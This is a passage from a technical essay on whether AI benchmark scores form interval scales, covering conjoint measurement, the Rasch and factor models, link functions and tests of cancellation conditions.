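Every row rises from left to right and every column rises from top to bottom, so independence holds. Now suppose that an additive scale exists. Model a on y beats b on x (40% against 35%), and b on z beats c on y (80% against 75%), so

f(a) + g(y) > f(b) + g(x)

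f(b) + g(z) > f(c) + g(y)

Add the two inequalities. Both f(b) and g(y) appear on each side, so they cancel, leaving

f(a) + g(z) > f(c) + g(x)

Model a should therefore beat c when a takes z and c takes x, but a scores 45% and c scores 60%. So no numbers for ability and ease can reproduce the order of these results. Transforming the percentages would not help, because the argument depends only on their order.

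No single value for how much easier z is than y fits these scores. For model a, the change from y to z adds only 5 points, which leaves a on z behind b on y, so the change is worth less than b's lead over a. For model b, it adds 30 points, enough to overtake c on y, so the change is worth more than c's lead over b. But comparing both leads with the change from x to y shows that c's lead over b is larger than b's lead over a. The change from y to z would therefore have to be smaller than the smaller lead and larger than the larger one. Such scores could arise if, for example, z required some skill that a lacked almost completely.

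If a's score on z were 65% instead of 45%, an additive scale would fit the table. Adding abilities of 0, 1 and 4 for a, b and c to ease values of 0, 2 and 5.5 for x, y and z would then put all nine results in the right order. Abilities of 0, 1 and 2.2 with ease values of 0, 1.1 and 2.8 would give the same order. Model c's lead over b is three times b's lead over a on the first scale and 1.2 times on the second. Every additive scale that fits the changed table makes c's lead over b larger than b's lead over a, but the order of the results doesn't determine how much larger.

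Real benchmark tables have the same limitation because they cover finitely many models and benchmarks and contain few exact ties. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* treats the uniqueness of scales in finite tables as a separate mathematical problem. The table for P, Q and R is also small, but its exact ties force the abilities to be equally spaced.

Without solvability, a table can pass both independence and double cancellation and still have no additive scale, as Perline, Wright and Wainer stress in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* (1979). Larger tables require further conditions, such as triple cancellation, which come from adding three or more inequalities. So a violation in exact success rates rules out an additive scale, but passing a few checks on a small table does not establish one. When the rates are estimated from a limited number of questions, we also need a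 statistical test to tell a real violation from chance.

### The Rasch model as a special case

Item response models give the probability of success as a curve, so it may not be obvious that any of them is additive. If P is the probability of success, the odds are P / (1 − P), and taking their logarithm turns the Rasch model into

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b

The right-hand side is ability plus ease, where ease is difficulty with the sign reversed. The log odds rise whenever the probability rises, so the probabilities have the same order as these sums. The model therefore satisfies independence, double cancellation and all the higher cancellation conditions. Vessonen's *The Complementarity of Psychometrics and the Representational Theory of Measurement* illustrates this with a table of Rasch probabilities that includes the results given above for P, Q and R. P, Q and R have abilities of −1, 0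 and 1, and the three benchmarks have difficulties of 1, 0 and −1.

In their textbook, Truong and Koyejo call the Rasch model "the measurement model", partly because comparisons between test-takers do not depend on the choice of items. Under this model, a given difference in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every item.

Additivity holds for the probabilities, or expected success rates, and not for single answers. It requires all items to have the same curve, shifted left or right according to their difficulty, but the curve need not be logistic. Perline and colleagues note that the theory of conjoint measurement does not specify how the probabilities are transformed, and that a model based on the normal distribution is also additive if all items have the same slope. Denny Borsboom therefore slightly overstated the case when he wrote in a mailing-list post, *Testing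 & Measurement* (2010), that conjoint measurement defined on probabilities is a Rasch model.

With enough exact data, the order of the results would even determine which curve to use, so the choice need not be a matter of convention. The comparisons between P, Q and R place a 73% success rate exactly halfway between 50% and 88%. The logistic curve also puts it there, but the normal curve puts it about 52% of the way, so the normal model would get some comparisons wrong. This difference would be too small to notice in an ordinary benchmark table.

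Multiple-choice questions don't fit this scheme well. Perline and colleagues point out that the Rasch model requires the probability of success to approach zero at low ability, whereas guessing keeps it well above zero. A weak AI model may therefore do better on a multiple-choice benchmark than on an open-answer one while a strong model does the reverse, which violates independence.

### When the slopes differ

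The same thing happens when benchmarks have different slopes, as they do in the Epoch Capabilities Index. Suppose benchmark x has a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0, and y has a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 0.5. An AI model with an ability of 0 succeeds on 50% of x and 27% of y. A model with an ability of 2 succeeds on 88% of x and 95% of y. So y is harder than x for the weaker model but easier for the stronger one. The curves cross at an ability of 1, where the success rate is 73% on both. Two logistic curves with different slopes always cross, because the quantities inside them, θ and 2(θ − 0.5) in this case, are straight lines with different gradients.

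Borsboom and Mellenbergh describe the unequal slopes as an interaction between person and item, which an additive model excludes. The AI models can still be ranked, because every curve rises with ability. If the curves also never cross, the benchmarks can be ranked too. But Heene and colleagues point out that curves can differ in shape without crossing, and then the order of the results still supports only ordinal scales.

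| Success curves | Conditions met | What the order of results supports |
|---|---|---|
| All rise, some cross | Independence for models only | A ranking of models |
| All rise, none cross | Independence for models and benchmarks | Rankings of both |
| One curve, shifted for each benchmark | All cancellation conditions | Interval scales, if solvability and the Archimedean condition also hold |

Unequal slopes do not make interval scales impossible, though they require a different theory. Krantz and Tversky developed *polynomial conjoint measurement* in the late 1960s for three or more factors that combine by addition and multiplication. An item response model with unequal slopes has the form

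(ability + ease) × slope

Among benchmarks with the same slope, the earlier conditions still apply. Comparisons between slopes have to satisfy *distributive cancellation*. If a, b, c and d are models, p, q, r and s are levels of ease, and u and v are slopes, then

if (a, p, u) ≽ (c, r, v), (b, q, u) ≽ (d, s, v) and (d, r, v) ≽ (b, p, u), then (a, q, u) ≽ (c, s, v)

The proof again consists of adding the inequalities and cancelling. The effect of slope must also reverse at a definite point. On a benchmark of difficulty 0, for example, increasing the slope from 0.5 to 2 lowers the success rate of a model with ability −1 from 38% to 12%, but raises that of a model with ability 1 from 62% to 88%.

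To check these conditions, a researcher needs to compare benchmarks that have the same difficulty but different slopes, and benchmarks that have the same slope but different difficulties. Ordinary benchmarks differ in both. A researcher could perhaps vary the slope by mixing very easy and very hard questions, which gives a flatter curve than using equally hard ones, but would first need an independent way to measure the questions' difficulty. In *Plausible measurement analogies to some psychometric models of test performance* (2011), Andrew Kyngdon showed that conjoint systems corresponding to the Rasch model and to the model with unequal slopes can both be built from established axioms, but he thought a theory of the behaviour itself was still missing.

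### Are probabilities the right kind of data?

Kyngdon argued in 2008 that the Rasch model is not conjoint measurement in the proper sense. In the tradition of *Foundations of Measurement*, numbers represent relations between real things, such as one rod being longer than another. Kyngdon objected that the Rasch model has no such relations to represent, because it orders probabilities, and nobody observes the probability that a given person will answer a given question correctly.

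Perline and colleagues accept that these probabilities can't be observed. To estimate one directly, a tester would need many independent answers from the same person to the same question, which is impossible to get. They instead group people with the same total score and count how many in each group solved the question. But the total score contains all the information about ability only if the Rasch model is true, so by grouping people this way they assume part of what the comparison is meant to check.

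Borsboom and Annemarie Zand Scholten replied to Kyngdon in *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008). They agreed that fitting a Rasch model does not automatically produce a conjoint measurement, but held that it could in principle. In their view, this depends on what counts as an empirical relation, which philosophers have not settled. Vessonen adds that the founders of conjoint measurement theory were less strict than their followers. The founders wrote of relations among "potential observations" and allowed statements about order to be inferred from data.

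Kyngdon's objection is weaker for AI models, because researchers can closely estimate the probability of a correct answer by repeating the question to a model that has no memory of earlier attempts. In any case, they can calculate the success rate on a whole benchmark by counting correct answers.

Better estimates don't answer Michell's objection that the equal intervals come from the errors. The Rasch model differs from the Guttman model only by a random error added to ability. Without that error, every entry in the table would be 0% or 100%. Nearly all comparisons would be ties, so we couldn't see which difference in ability makes up for which difference in difficulty. Heene and colleagues call this the *Rasch paradox*, because reducing error improves measurement in physics, but removing all the error here makes measurement impossible. The psychometrician Klaas Sijtsma denied that there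 was a paradox, but Heene and colleagues think he mistook a point about the theoretical model for one about errors in the data.

Michell (2004), in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, objects mainly to assuming the shape of the error distribution, which he considers the thing psychometricians know least about. He argues that if the shape is unknown, only the order of people and questions follows from the test results, unless the cancellation conditions hold. The paradox is therefore a serious problem for someone who assumes a logistic curve and reads distances from it, but less so for someone who shows that the success rates satisfy the cancellation conditions, because they don't have to know the shape in advance.

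Satisfying the conditions on one family of benchmarks justifies equal intervals only for ability on that family. Success rates depend partly on a benchmark's mix of questions, so another family with a different mix could also satisfy every condition and yet space the same models differently. Whether the spacing carries over to other families needs to be tested.

### When a ratio scale follows

The Rasch model also has a form in which ability and difficulty combine by division. If we write ξ (xi) for e^θ and δ (delta) for e^b, then

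P / (1 − P) = ξ / δ

Doubling ξ doubles the odds of success on every item. If we take the odds themselves as the outcome, only the unit of ξ is arbitrary, so ξ has a ratio scale and "twice as able" means having twice the odds. A model with θ = 1.8 has about 2.5 times the odds of one with θ = 0.9 on the same item, even though its usual score, θ, is only twice as high. The odds ratio would stay the same if we added 100 to every ability and difficulty.

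A model with ξ = 0 would have zero odds of solving any item, however easy. The zero of ξ is thus a true zero for success on tests of a certain kind, but calling it a complete absence of capability would need a separate argument.

The order of the results is not enough to establish this ratio scale. If we square every ξ and every δ, the results stay in the same order, but a model that was twice as able as another becomes four times as able. We can rule out the squares only by requiring the numbers to give the odds themselves, not just their order.

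Order alone doesn't even require us to add ability and ease. Luce and Tukey's theorem covers the case where we represent their joint effect by a sum, but we could equally use a product. Three models with θ of 0, 1 and 1.9 have gaps of 1 and 0.9, so the lower gap is larger. In the product representation, their values of ξ are 1, 2.7 and 6.7, with gaps of 1.7 and 4.0, so the upper gap is larger. On either scale, however, the lower gap offsets a larger change in difficulty than the upper gap does, and this is the comparison that the conjoint conditions justify. Similarly, if the best model gains one unit of θ every year, progress is linear in θ and exponential in ξ, which grows 2.7-fold a year. On both scales, each year's gain offsets the same increase in difficulty.

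## What factor analysis and item response models leave undetermined

An analyst can fit a factor model or an item response model without checking the cancellation conditions, and the software will still return scores. But if the model predicts exactly the same benchmark results from two different sets of scores, benchmark data cannot distinguish between them, so the choice is the analyst's. The sets may differ only in their unit, which is harmless, but they may also differ in the relative sizes of the gaps between scores, or even in the order of the AI models.

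### The zero and the unit

The logistic model depends on ability and difficulty only through a(θ − b). Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves θ − b unchanged, and doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves a(θ − b) unchanged. *Computational strategies and estimation performance with Bayesian semiparametric Item Response Theory models* (2021) works through this algebra for the model with unequal slopes. In the factor model, doubling every η and halving every loading likewise leaves λη unchanged. Reversing the sign of both does too, so the analyst decides that higher scores mean better models.

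Fitting the model therefore requires a convention for the scale's zero and unit. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, score more than 80 language models on mathematics problems and fix the mean ability at 0 and its standard deviation at 1. *Accounting for Measurement Bias* (2025), a paper on ranking countries by their pupils' test results, instead sets the slope of one item to 1. Switching between such conventions is an affine transformation, so the choice is harmless for an interval scale. It matters only when someone compares a one-point gap in one analysis with a one-point gap in another, where a different collection of models has set the unit.

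### Rotation

A model with two factors has a further freedom. Its equation is

x = λ₁η₁ + λ₂η₂ + ε

If the two factors are uncorrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings on the first factor plus the product of their loadings on the second. Here are two sets of loadings for the same four invented benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Analysis 1, first factor | Analysis 1, second factor | Analysis 2, first factor | Analysis 2, second factor |
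|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Science | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Coding | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| Debugging | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.28 | 0.71 |

In Analysis 1, mathematics and science correlate at 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, and mathematics and coding at 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.40. Analysis 2 gives the same two correlations, and both analyses fit any data equally well. But someone who saw only Analysis 1 would report a general capability behind all four benchmarks, plus a contrast between academic questions and software, while someone who saw only Analysis 2 would report two separate abilities.

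We can plot each benchmark as a point whose coordinates are its two loadings. Analysis 2 keeps the points in place and turns the axes by 45 degrees. Turning the axes is called *rotation*, and any other angle would fit the data equally well. Analysts usually choose an angle that makes the factors easy to name, for example by bringing as many loadings as possible close to zero.

Rotation also changes the AI models' scores. Suppose model D scores 1.0 on the general factor and 0.2 on the contrast, while model E scores 0.8 and 0.9, so D leads on the general factor. After the rotation, D scores 0.85 and 0.57, E scores 1.20 and −0.07, and E leads on the first factor. The first factors of the two analyses are different quantities, so the analyses don't contradict each other. But if each analyst publishes the first factor as "capability", the published rankings will disagree.

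A confirmatory analysis stops the axes from rotating by fixing some loadings at zero, so their angle depends on the researcher's hypothesis. Rotation is a problem only if the battery measures more than one thing, because a single factor has no other axis to rotate with.

### Factor scores are not unique

Even with one factor and exactly known loadings, the benchmark results don't determine the factor scores. Each AI model in the three-benchmark example has three results but four unknowns (its η and three residuals). In 1955 Louis Guttman worked out how far apart two equally valid sets of scores can be.

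The calculation starts by dividing, for each benchmark, the variance that the factor accounts for by the variance that it leaves over. For loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, this gives

0.81/0.19 + 0.64/0.36 + 0.49/0.51 = 4.26 + 1.78 + 0.96 = 7.00

The squared correlation between the factor and its best estimate is this total divided by one more than the total:

ρ² = 7.00 / 8.00 = 0.875

We can therefore write η as the best estimate plus a remainder u, where the estimate has a variance of 0.875 and u has a variance of 0.125. The model requires u to have that variance and to be uncorrelated with every benchmark, and nothing else. If some u meets the requirement, so does −u. The scores "estimate plus u" and "estimate minus u" thus fit the same correlations with the same loadings, and the correlation between them is

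0.875 − 0.125 = 0.75

The standard deviation of u is √0.125, or 0.35, which is the typical error of the scores for models A, B and C. If u is 0.35 for B and −0.35 for C, then B scores 1.17 and C scores 0.03. If the signs are reversed, B scores 0.47 and C scores 0.73. Both sets of scores satisfy the model, although they rank B and C in opposite orders.

The number of such sets is unlimited, as the statistician Niels Waller pointed out in a passage quoted in the Personality Project's software documentation, which adds that researchers have known of the problem for almost a century and rarely report it. At a squared correlation of 50%, two valid sets of scores could be completely uncorrelated. *How does the elimination of group mean-differences affect factor score determinacy?* (2023) treats 50% as the bare minimum and 80% or 90% as a more reasonable standard. The problem shrinks as benchmarks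 are added. Twelve benchmarks that all correlated with one another at 0.79, the average in Zhu's leaderboard data, would reach about 98%, and two valid sets would then correlate at 0.96 or more.

So with a large battery of closely related benchmarks, indeterminacy amounts to a little noise in each model's score. It could still affect a trend, because u must be uncorrelated with the benchmarks in the table but may be correlated with something outside it, such as release date. In that case, η would rise at a different rate from the estimates.

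### A bend that all the benchmarks share

Adding benchmarks does not help justify the assumption that scores rise linearly with ability. Suppose five models have the following accuracies on benchmarks X, Y and Z, with no noise.

| Model | X | Y | Z | Ability, version 1 | Ability, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% | 4% | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 30% | 45% | 9% | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 40% | 60% | 16% | 4 | 16 |
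| 4 | 50% | 75% | 25% | 5 | 25 |
| 5 | 60% | 90% | 36% | 6 | 36 |

Accuracy on Y is always 1.5 times accuracy on X, so plotting one against the other gives a straight line. In version 1, both accuracies are proportional to ability, and the models are equally spaced. In version 2, both are proportional to the square root of ability, and the gaps between models grow from 5 to 11. The plot is the same in both versions, because the two accuracies in version 2 curve with ability in the same way. A factor analyst who assumes that accuracy rises in a straight line with ability will therefore get version 1 whether or not it is true.

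A graph of Z against X curves upwards, so no ability scale can make X, Y and Z all straight. The data still don't show which of them are curved. Version 1 makes X and Y straight and Z curved, while version 2 makes Z straight and X and Y curved. Version 1 has more straight benchmarks, but that is hardly a reason to prefer it, since the next two benchmarks added might be straight in version 2.

Accuracy also cannot exceed 100%, but the linear model predicts that a sufficiently able AI system will score above that. Accuracy must therefore rise more slowly with ability as systems approach the limit. The S-shaped curve of an item response model avoids the impossible predictions, but the analyst has to choose the curve.

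### Lord's argument about the link function

The subtraction and division forms of the Rasch model make the same predictions but space the AI models differently. In the notation of the statistician Allan Birnbaum, whose chapter *Some Latent Trait Models* appeared in Lord and Novick's 1968 textbook, the division form is

P(correct) = θ\* / (θ\* + b\*)

where θ\* = e^θ and b\* = e^b. The equally spaced abilities 0, 1 and 2 become 1, 2.72 and 7.39, so the upper gap is now 2.7 times the lower one.

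The same is true of any order-preserving transformation g, not just the exponential function. If we replace each ability θ with g(θ) and redraw each item's curve so that the chance of success at g(θ) is what it was at θ, every AI model keeps its chance of success on every item. Every possible table of right and wrong answers then has the same probability as before. *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement* (Ballou, 2009) quotes the psychometrician Robert Mislevy, who concluded that a good fit cannot justify treating the scores as more than ordinal.

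Frederic Lord made the argument with a transformation that he had a practical reason to use. In six sets of test data, Lord (1975), in *The 'ability' scale in item characteristic curve theory*, found that harder items tended to have steeper slopes. He regarded this as unpleasant, and got rid of it by stretching the ability scale. The new ability, ω (omega), was proportional to

−0.27 + 1.1694θ + 0.2252θ² + 0.0286θ³

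| θ | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e^θ | 0.14 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 2.72 | 7.39 |
| ω (up to a constant factor) | −1.94 | −1.24 | −0.27 | 1.15 | 3.20 |

On Lord's ω scale, the step from θ = 1 to θ = 2 is almost three times as large as the step from θ = −2 to θ = −1. If the best AI model rose from θ = −2 to θ = 2 at one unit a year, its progress would be steady on the θ scale, but on the ω scale it would gain almost three times as much in the fourth year as in the first. Ballou quotes Lord's conclusion that there was "no firm basis for preferring the θ scale to the ω scale".

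The equal intervals of θ therefore come from the analyst's choice of the logistic curve. Once that choice is made, *Accounting for Measurement Bias* shows that, for its logistic model, only linear transformations of ability leave the predicted answers unchanged, so the data determine the rest of the scale.

An analyst could fix the distribution of ability instead of the curve. *Extended Asymptotic Identifiability of Nonparametric Item Response Models* (He, 2023) lets each item have almost any rising curve but requires ability to be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that an ability of 0.8 means being ahead of 80% of test-takers. The paper proves that a long enough test then determines all the curves. If an analyst leaves both the curves and the distribution open, the data generally determine neither, as Chen and colleagues also warn.

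This is a poor way to get intervals for AI models, because the spread of ability in the table depends on which models developers released and which of those were tested. Adding fifty small models to the table would change the gaps between the large models' scores.

### When one scale makes all the curves alike

Lord's argument leaves out a constraint on redrawing the curves. Birnbaum had noted that the choice of curve is a convention only for a single item. For one item, we may draw any rising curve and define ability so that the curve is correct. The data then determine the curves of all the other items, so any claim about their shape could turn out to be false.

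We can look up how much ability a model needs for a given chance of success on each of two items, one of difficulty 0 and one of difficulty 1.

| Chance of success | θ, easier item | θ, harder item | Distance | e^θ, easier item | e^θ, harder item | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.72 | 1.72 |
| 73% | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 7.39 | 4.67 |

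On the θ scale the curves are parallel, since reaching the same probability of success on the harder item always takes exactly one more unit. On the e^θ scale the distance between the curves grows as ability increases. Levine (1968), in *Transformations Which Render Curves Parallel*, proved that not every set of curves can be made parallel, and that, under general conditions, any two scales that make a set parallel are linear transformations of each other, so they differ only in their zero and unit. If such a scale exists, its existence is therefore an empirical fact about the items.

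Ballou makes the same reply in terms of conjoint measurement, arguing that arbitrarily stretching the scale loses the information about which differences in ability offset the same switch from one item to another.

Benchmarks usually differ in slope as well as difficulty, so their curves can't be parallel. Levine (1971), in *Transforming Curves into Curves With the Same Shape*, extended the theory to curves that become identical after a shift and a stretch, as the logistic model with unequal slopes assumes. Allowing stretches weakens the result in one case, when all items have the same slope. In the table, the harder item's values of e^θ are all 2.72 times those of the easier item, so its curve is a stretched copy. Both θ and e^θ then give curves of the same shape, and the only basis for choosing between them is a preference for shifts over stretches.

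Unequal slopes remove this ambiguity. An item with a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 0 reaches 27%, 50% and 73% at e^θ values of 0.61, 1.00 and 1.65. The interval from 50% to 73% is therefore 1.65 times as wide as the interval from 27% to 50%, compared with 2.72 times for the items with a slope of 1. Shifting or stretching a curve cannot alter this ratio, so the e^θ scale no longer gives all the curves the same shape, while the θ scale still does. *Transforming a Family of Curves into a Family of Curves* (Levine, 1976) gives a condition for reducing the problem to one about parallel curves, which concerns the same difference between equal and unequal slopes. The group associated with the curves must be non-abelian, meaning that the order of its operations can change the result. Two shifts give the same result in either order, but a shift and a stretch generally do not.

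Unequal slopes rule out a simple additive scale, but they can help fix the intervals if the item response curves share a shape. In that case, switching to Lord's ω scale would make the slopes unrelated to difficulty, but the curves would no longer share a shape.

### Why prefer that scale?

If the curves do share a shape on exactly one scale, that scale is a legitimate interval scale of something, but other interval scales may describe the same models. Ballou illustrates this with a factory that rotates thirty workers among thirty machines and records only the daily output of each pair. A measurement theorist finds that the outputs satisfy the conjoint conditions and uses them to scale the workers. An engineer with a stopwatch then discovers that output is the share of time the worker is attentive multiplied by the share of time the machine is running. The engineer proposes the worker's share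 as the natural measure of a worker.

If three workers are attentive 40%, 60% and 90% of the time, the gaps between them on the engineer's scale are 20 and 30 percentage points. On the theorist's scale, which is the logarithm of the engineer's, the gaps are equal. On a machine that runs two-thirds of the time, the second worker produces as much as the first does on a perfect machine, and the third produces as much as the second does on a perfect machine. Ballou concludes that both experts are right and that the firm has to decide which property it cares about.

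On a scale with parallel curves, raising the chance of success from 10% to 90% takes the same gain in ability on a very hard question as on a very easy one. Many people would find this odd in a measure of achievement. A teacher might say that the hard question takes far longer to master, and an AI developer might say that training a model to answer it takes far more computation. If so, the scale compresses the top end relative to a scale based on effort.

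Ballou suspects that something like this happened to an American school test, the Comprehensive Test of Basic Skills, when its publisher first scaled it with an item response model in 1981. Average scores in mathematical computation rose by 186 points between the first and second grades, by 14 between the fifth and sixth, and not at all between the eleventh and twelfth. The standard deviation fell from 158 points in the first grade to 20 in the twelfth. Pupils may learn less arithmetic each year and become more alike, or a point may represent a larger difference in skill at the top of the scale. We can't tell from the scores which is right, because both explanations fit the same answers.

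Equal gaps on the parallel scale have the same effect on every benchmark, but that is no reason to expect them to have equal economic value or pose equal danger.

### How much data it takes to tell curves apart

The usual alternative to the logistic curve is the normal curve, which is almost the same in the middle of the range. Birnbaum reports that, after rescaling by a factor of 1.7, the two never differ by as much as one percentage point. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) finds much larger differences for two other link functions. The complementary log-log curve rises slowly at first and approaches 100% quickly, while the Cauchy curve approaches 100% very slowly.

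The statisticians Chambers and Cox calculated in 1967 that an experiment with three dose levels needs about 1,000 observations for even modest sensitivity to the difference between the logistic and normal curves. An AI evaluator can easily collect 1,000 answers but, unlike a drug experimenter who knows the doses, has to estimate the abilities from the same answers used to infer the curve. No number of answers from a single benchmark is enough, because any rising curve can fit them. Evidence about the curve has to come from several benchmarks, by checking whether one link gives all their curves the same shape.

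The choice matters most near the ceiling. The next table gives the sizes of two improvements, in units of the ability gain that takes a model from 50% to 73%.

| Link function | From 88% to 95% | From 99% to 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Normal | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Logistic | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Cauchy | 4.6 | about 320 |

The two curves are hard to tell apart, but they differ by a factor of almost two in the size of the last step. To decide between them from that part of the range, an evaluator would need enough questions to measure failure rates of one in a thousand, and an answer key with errors on fewer than one question in a thousand.

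Researchers often choose a link function for convenience. Xu and colleagues chose the normal curve for its "desirable mathematical properties", which help with their proofs and algorithms. They judged their statistical model by how well it predicts unseen answers, how few questions and language models it needs, and how consistently it ranks language models across benchmarks. A statistical model could do well on all of these measures and still get the intervals between scores wrong.

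The true curve may also differ systematically from all the standard ones. Bolt and Liao (2022), in *Item Complexity*, expect complex items to have asymmetric curves, and warn that this matters particularly for applications that assume an interval scale. Suppose an AI model must get all ten steps of a task right, and its chance on each step follows the logistic curve with a difficulty of 0. As its ability at the steps rises from 0 to 4 in increments of 1, its chance of completing the task rises from 0.1% to 4%, 28%, 62% and 83%. An analyst who fits a logistic curve only to whether each task was completed would infer gains of 3.8, 2.1, 1.4 and 1.1 units, so steady progress would look like a slowdown.

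The opposite error can occur when an analyst fits one logistic curve to a whole group of questions, as Kearns does, and the questions differ in difficulty. Suppose half of a benchmark's questions have a difficulty of −2 and half have a difficulty of 2. As ability rises from 0 to 4 in steps of 1, the average score rises from 50% to 61%, 74%, 86% and 94%. A single logistic curve for the whole benchmark would convert these scores into ability gains of 0.45, 0.60, 0.78 and 0.90, so steady progress would appear to double in speed. With several benchmarks, some of the mismatch would show up as poor fit, but the rest could distort the ability scale itself. *Latent Impact and Differential Item Functioning Analysis for Asymmetric IRT Models* (2026) raises this possibility for symmetric models fitted to asymmetric data.

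## Tests of the equal-interval assumption and their results

If equal intervals depend on how different items' curves relate, analysts need to test those relations. Some tests check only whether the items rank test-takers consistently, while others check the cancellation conditions, under which order alone yields equal intervals. Researchers in education and psychology often assume interval scales but rarely verify them, according to *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples*.

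### Counting violations

The most direct test is to count how often double cancellation fails. Perline and colleagues did this for two sets of human data. One recorded nine yes-or-no items, such as history of drug use, for 490 released convicts. The United States Board of Parole used these items to predict who would complete parole. The other set contained the answers of 1,094 Danish military recruits to part of an intelligence test. Rasch had used the recruits' data as an example that fit his model well.

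In each case, Perline and colleagues grouped people by total score and calculated the proportion of each group that passed each item. The parole table had eight score groups and nine items. There are 56 ways to choose three groups and 84 ways to choose three items, so the table contains 56 × 84 = 4,704 three-by-three subtables. Double cancellation can be tested only in those where the inequalities in its two premises have the same direction.

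| | Parole items | Danish recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the full table | 8 × 9 | 13 × 7 |
| Small tables that test double cancellation | 2,916 of 4,704 | 5,586 of 10,010 |
| Violations | 690 (24%) | 625 (11%) |
| Stress | 27.1% | 9.5% |
| Slopes for ability and for ease | 0.86 and 0.72 | 0.93 and 0.92 |

The last two rows come from a computer program. It searches for the order-preserving transformation that brings the proportions closest to a sum of ability and ease. Stress is the discrepancy that remains. Joseph Kruskal, who designed the program, regarded a stress of 20% as a poor fit in a related field. The slopes compare the program's scales with those of the Rasch model. Conjoint measurement gives ability and ease the same unit, so the two slopes should be equal, and they almost are for the recruits.

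The parole items fail because their order of difficulty changes with total score, which violates independence. In the raw table, 64% of people with a total score of 2 passed the item on drug history and 6% passed the item on prior incarcerations. Among those with a score of 6, 78% passed the drug history item and 95% passed the prior incarcerations item.

The recruits did better, but not as well as listeners in a 1972 study of how loudness combines across the two ears, where the violation rate was between 0.2% and 2.6%.

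We can roughly estimate how often items that support only rankings would violate double cancellation. Nine different success rates in a three-by-three table can be ordered in 42 ways that satisfy independence. Double cancellation is not tested in 20 of these orders, holds in 16 and fails in 6. If all 42 orders were equally likely, 27% of the tables that test it (6 of 22) would be violations, and the parole items did little better than this. One small table is weak evidence, because under the same assumption, items that support only rankings would avoid a violation 36 times out of 42.

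Noise, however, produces violations even when equal intervals exist. In the earlier table for models P, Q and R, double cancellation involves three comparisons, and all three are exact ties (27% against 27%, 73% against 73%, and 50% against 50%). Estimated success rates almost never tie exactly. If chance decides which estimate is higher in each comparison, the estimates violate double cancellation a quarter of the time, even though the true rates fit an additive scale. Asking more questions doesn't help, because the true rates are still tied and chance still decides which estimate is higher. Many of the recruits' proportions lie between 98% and 100%, where near-ties are common, so some of their 11% is probably noise.

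A table can also pass the double cancellation test simply because its models differ much more in ability than its benchmarks do in difficulty. Suppose three models have abilities of −3, 0 and 3, and three benchmarks have difficulties of −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The better of any two models then scores higher even if it takes the hardest benchmark and the other takes the easiest, so double cancellation must hold. It would still hold if the middle model's ability were −1 instead of 0, so passing the test gives no information about the spacing between the models.

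### Tests that allow for sampling error

No additive scale fits the earlier table for models a, b and c, but that result assumes the success rates are exact. With 100 questions per benchmark, the gap between 40% and 35% has a standard error of about 7 points, so the violation of additivity could easily be due to chance. Each benchmark would need about 750 questions for all three gaps involved to be at least two standard errors wide.

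In 2001, the psychologist George Karabatsos published a test that accounts for such errors. It uses the same kind of table of score groups and items, but treats each proportion as an estimate of an unknown probability. A computer draws thousands of sets of probabilities that are plausible given the data and obey the order that the cancellation conditions require. An observed proportion counts as a violation if it falls outside the range that contains 95% of the values drawn for it. As in the direct count, the result is a percentage of violations, but it excludes small departures that chance could explain.

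Domingue (2012) improved the method in the dissertation *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales* and tried it on simulated data. The improved method could distinguish data that met the cancellation conditions from data that did not, and it was sensitive to item-side violations such as crossing curves. Results for real tests were mixed, and one existing scale that seemed to satisfy the conditions under Karabatsos's version failed under Domingue's. In an article with the same title, Domingue (2014) evaluated the improved method further and applied it to a reading test designed by its developers to support equal intervals. The *ConjointChecks* software checks a sample of three-by-three tables rather than all of them, according to its RDocumentation entry (2024).

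Kyngdon tested the Lexile scale, which rates readers' ability and texts' difficulty on a single scale. According to Wikipedia's article on conjoint measurement, the data satisfied the cancellation conditions only after Kyngdon rearranged the table in a way that contradicted the Lexile difficulties. This suggests that any additive scale for these readers and items would differ from the published one, which is a more damaging result than scattered violations would be.

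These tests need a lot of data. *Applying Bayesian checks* simulated tests of different lengths with 250 and 1,000 test-takers. With 250, the method often missed the violations built into the data, but with 1,000 it worked quite consistently. The percentage of violations was also impossible to interpret on its own. The remedy was to check whether it was higher in the real data than in many artificial data sets for which the Rasch model is true.

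Data that pass double cancellation may still violate higher conditions, such as triple cancellation. *On Bayesian Testing of Additive Conjoint Measurement Axioms Using Synthetic Likelihood* (Karabatsos, 2017) therefore presents a single test of the whole hierarchy of cancellation conditions. This test covers only the models and items in the table. Solvability and the Archimedean condition concern models and items that may not exist, so no finite table can verify them completely.

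Scores that fail a test of the assumption may be only slightly distorted. Domingue found that applying the Rasch model to certain data that violate it compresses the estimates at low abilities, but the effect was small in simulated comparisons of schools and educational programmes. Mild compression could matter more for AI models, because they have moved a long way up their scales. It would make early progress look slower than it was and exaggerate a later speed-up.

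### Rasch fit statistics

Developers of tests for people more often report two statistics called *infit* and *outfit*. For each answer, the analyst subtracts the probability of success that the Rasch model predicted, p, from the score (1 or 0), squares the difference, and divides by p(1 − p), the variance expected from chance. If a person with a 90% chance of success fails, the value is 0.81 / 0.09 = 9. If they succeed, it is 0.01 / 0.09 = 0.11. Failures should occur one time in ten, so the values should average 1.

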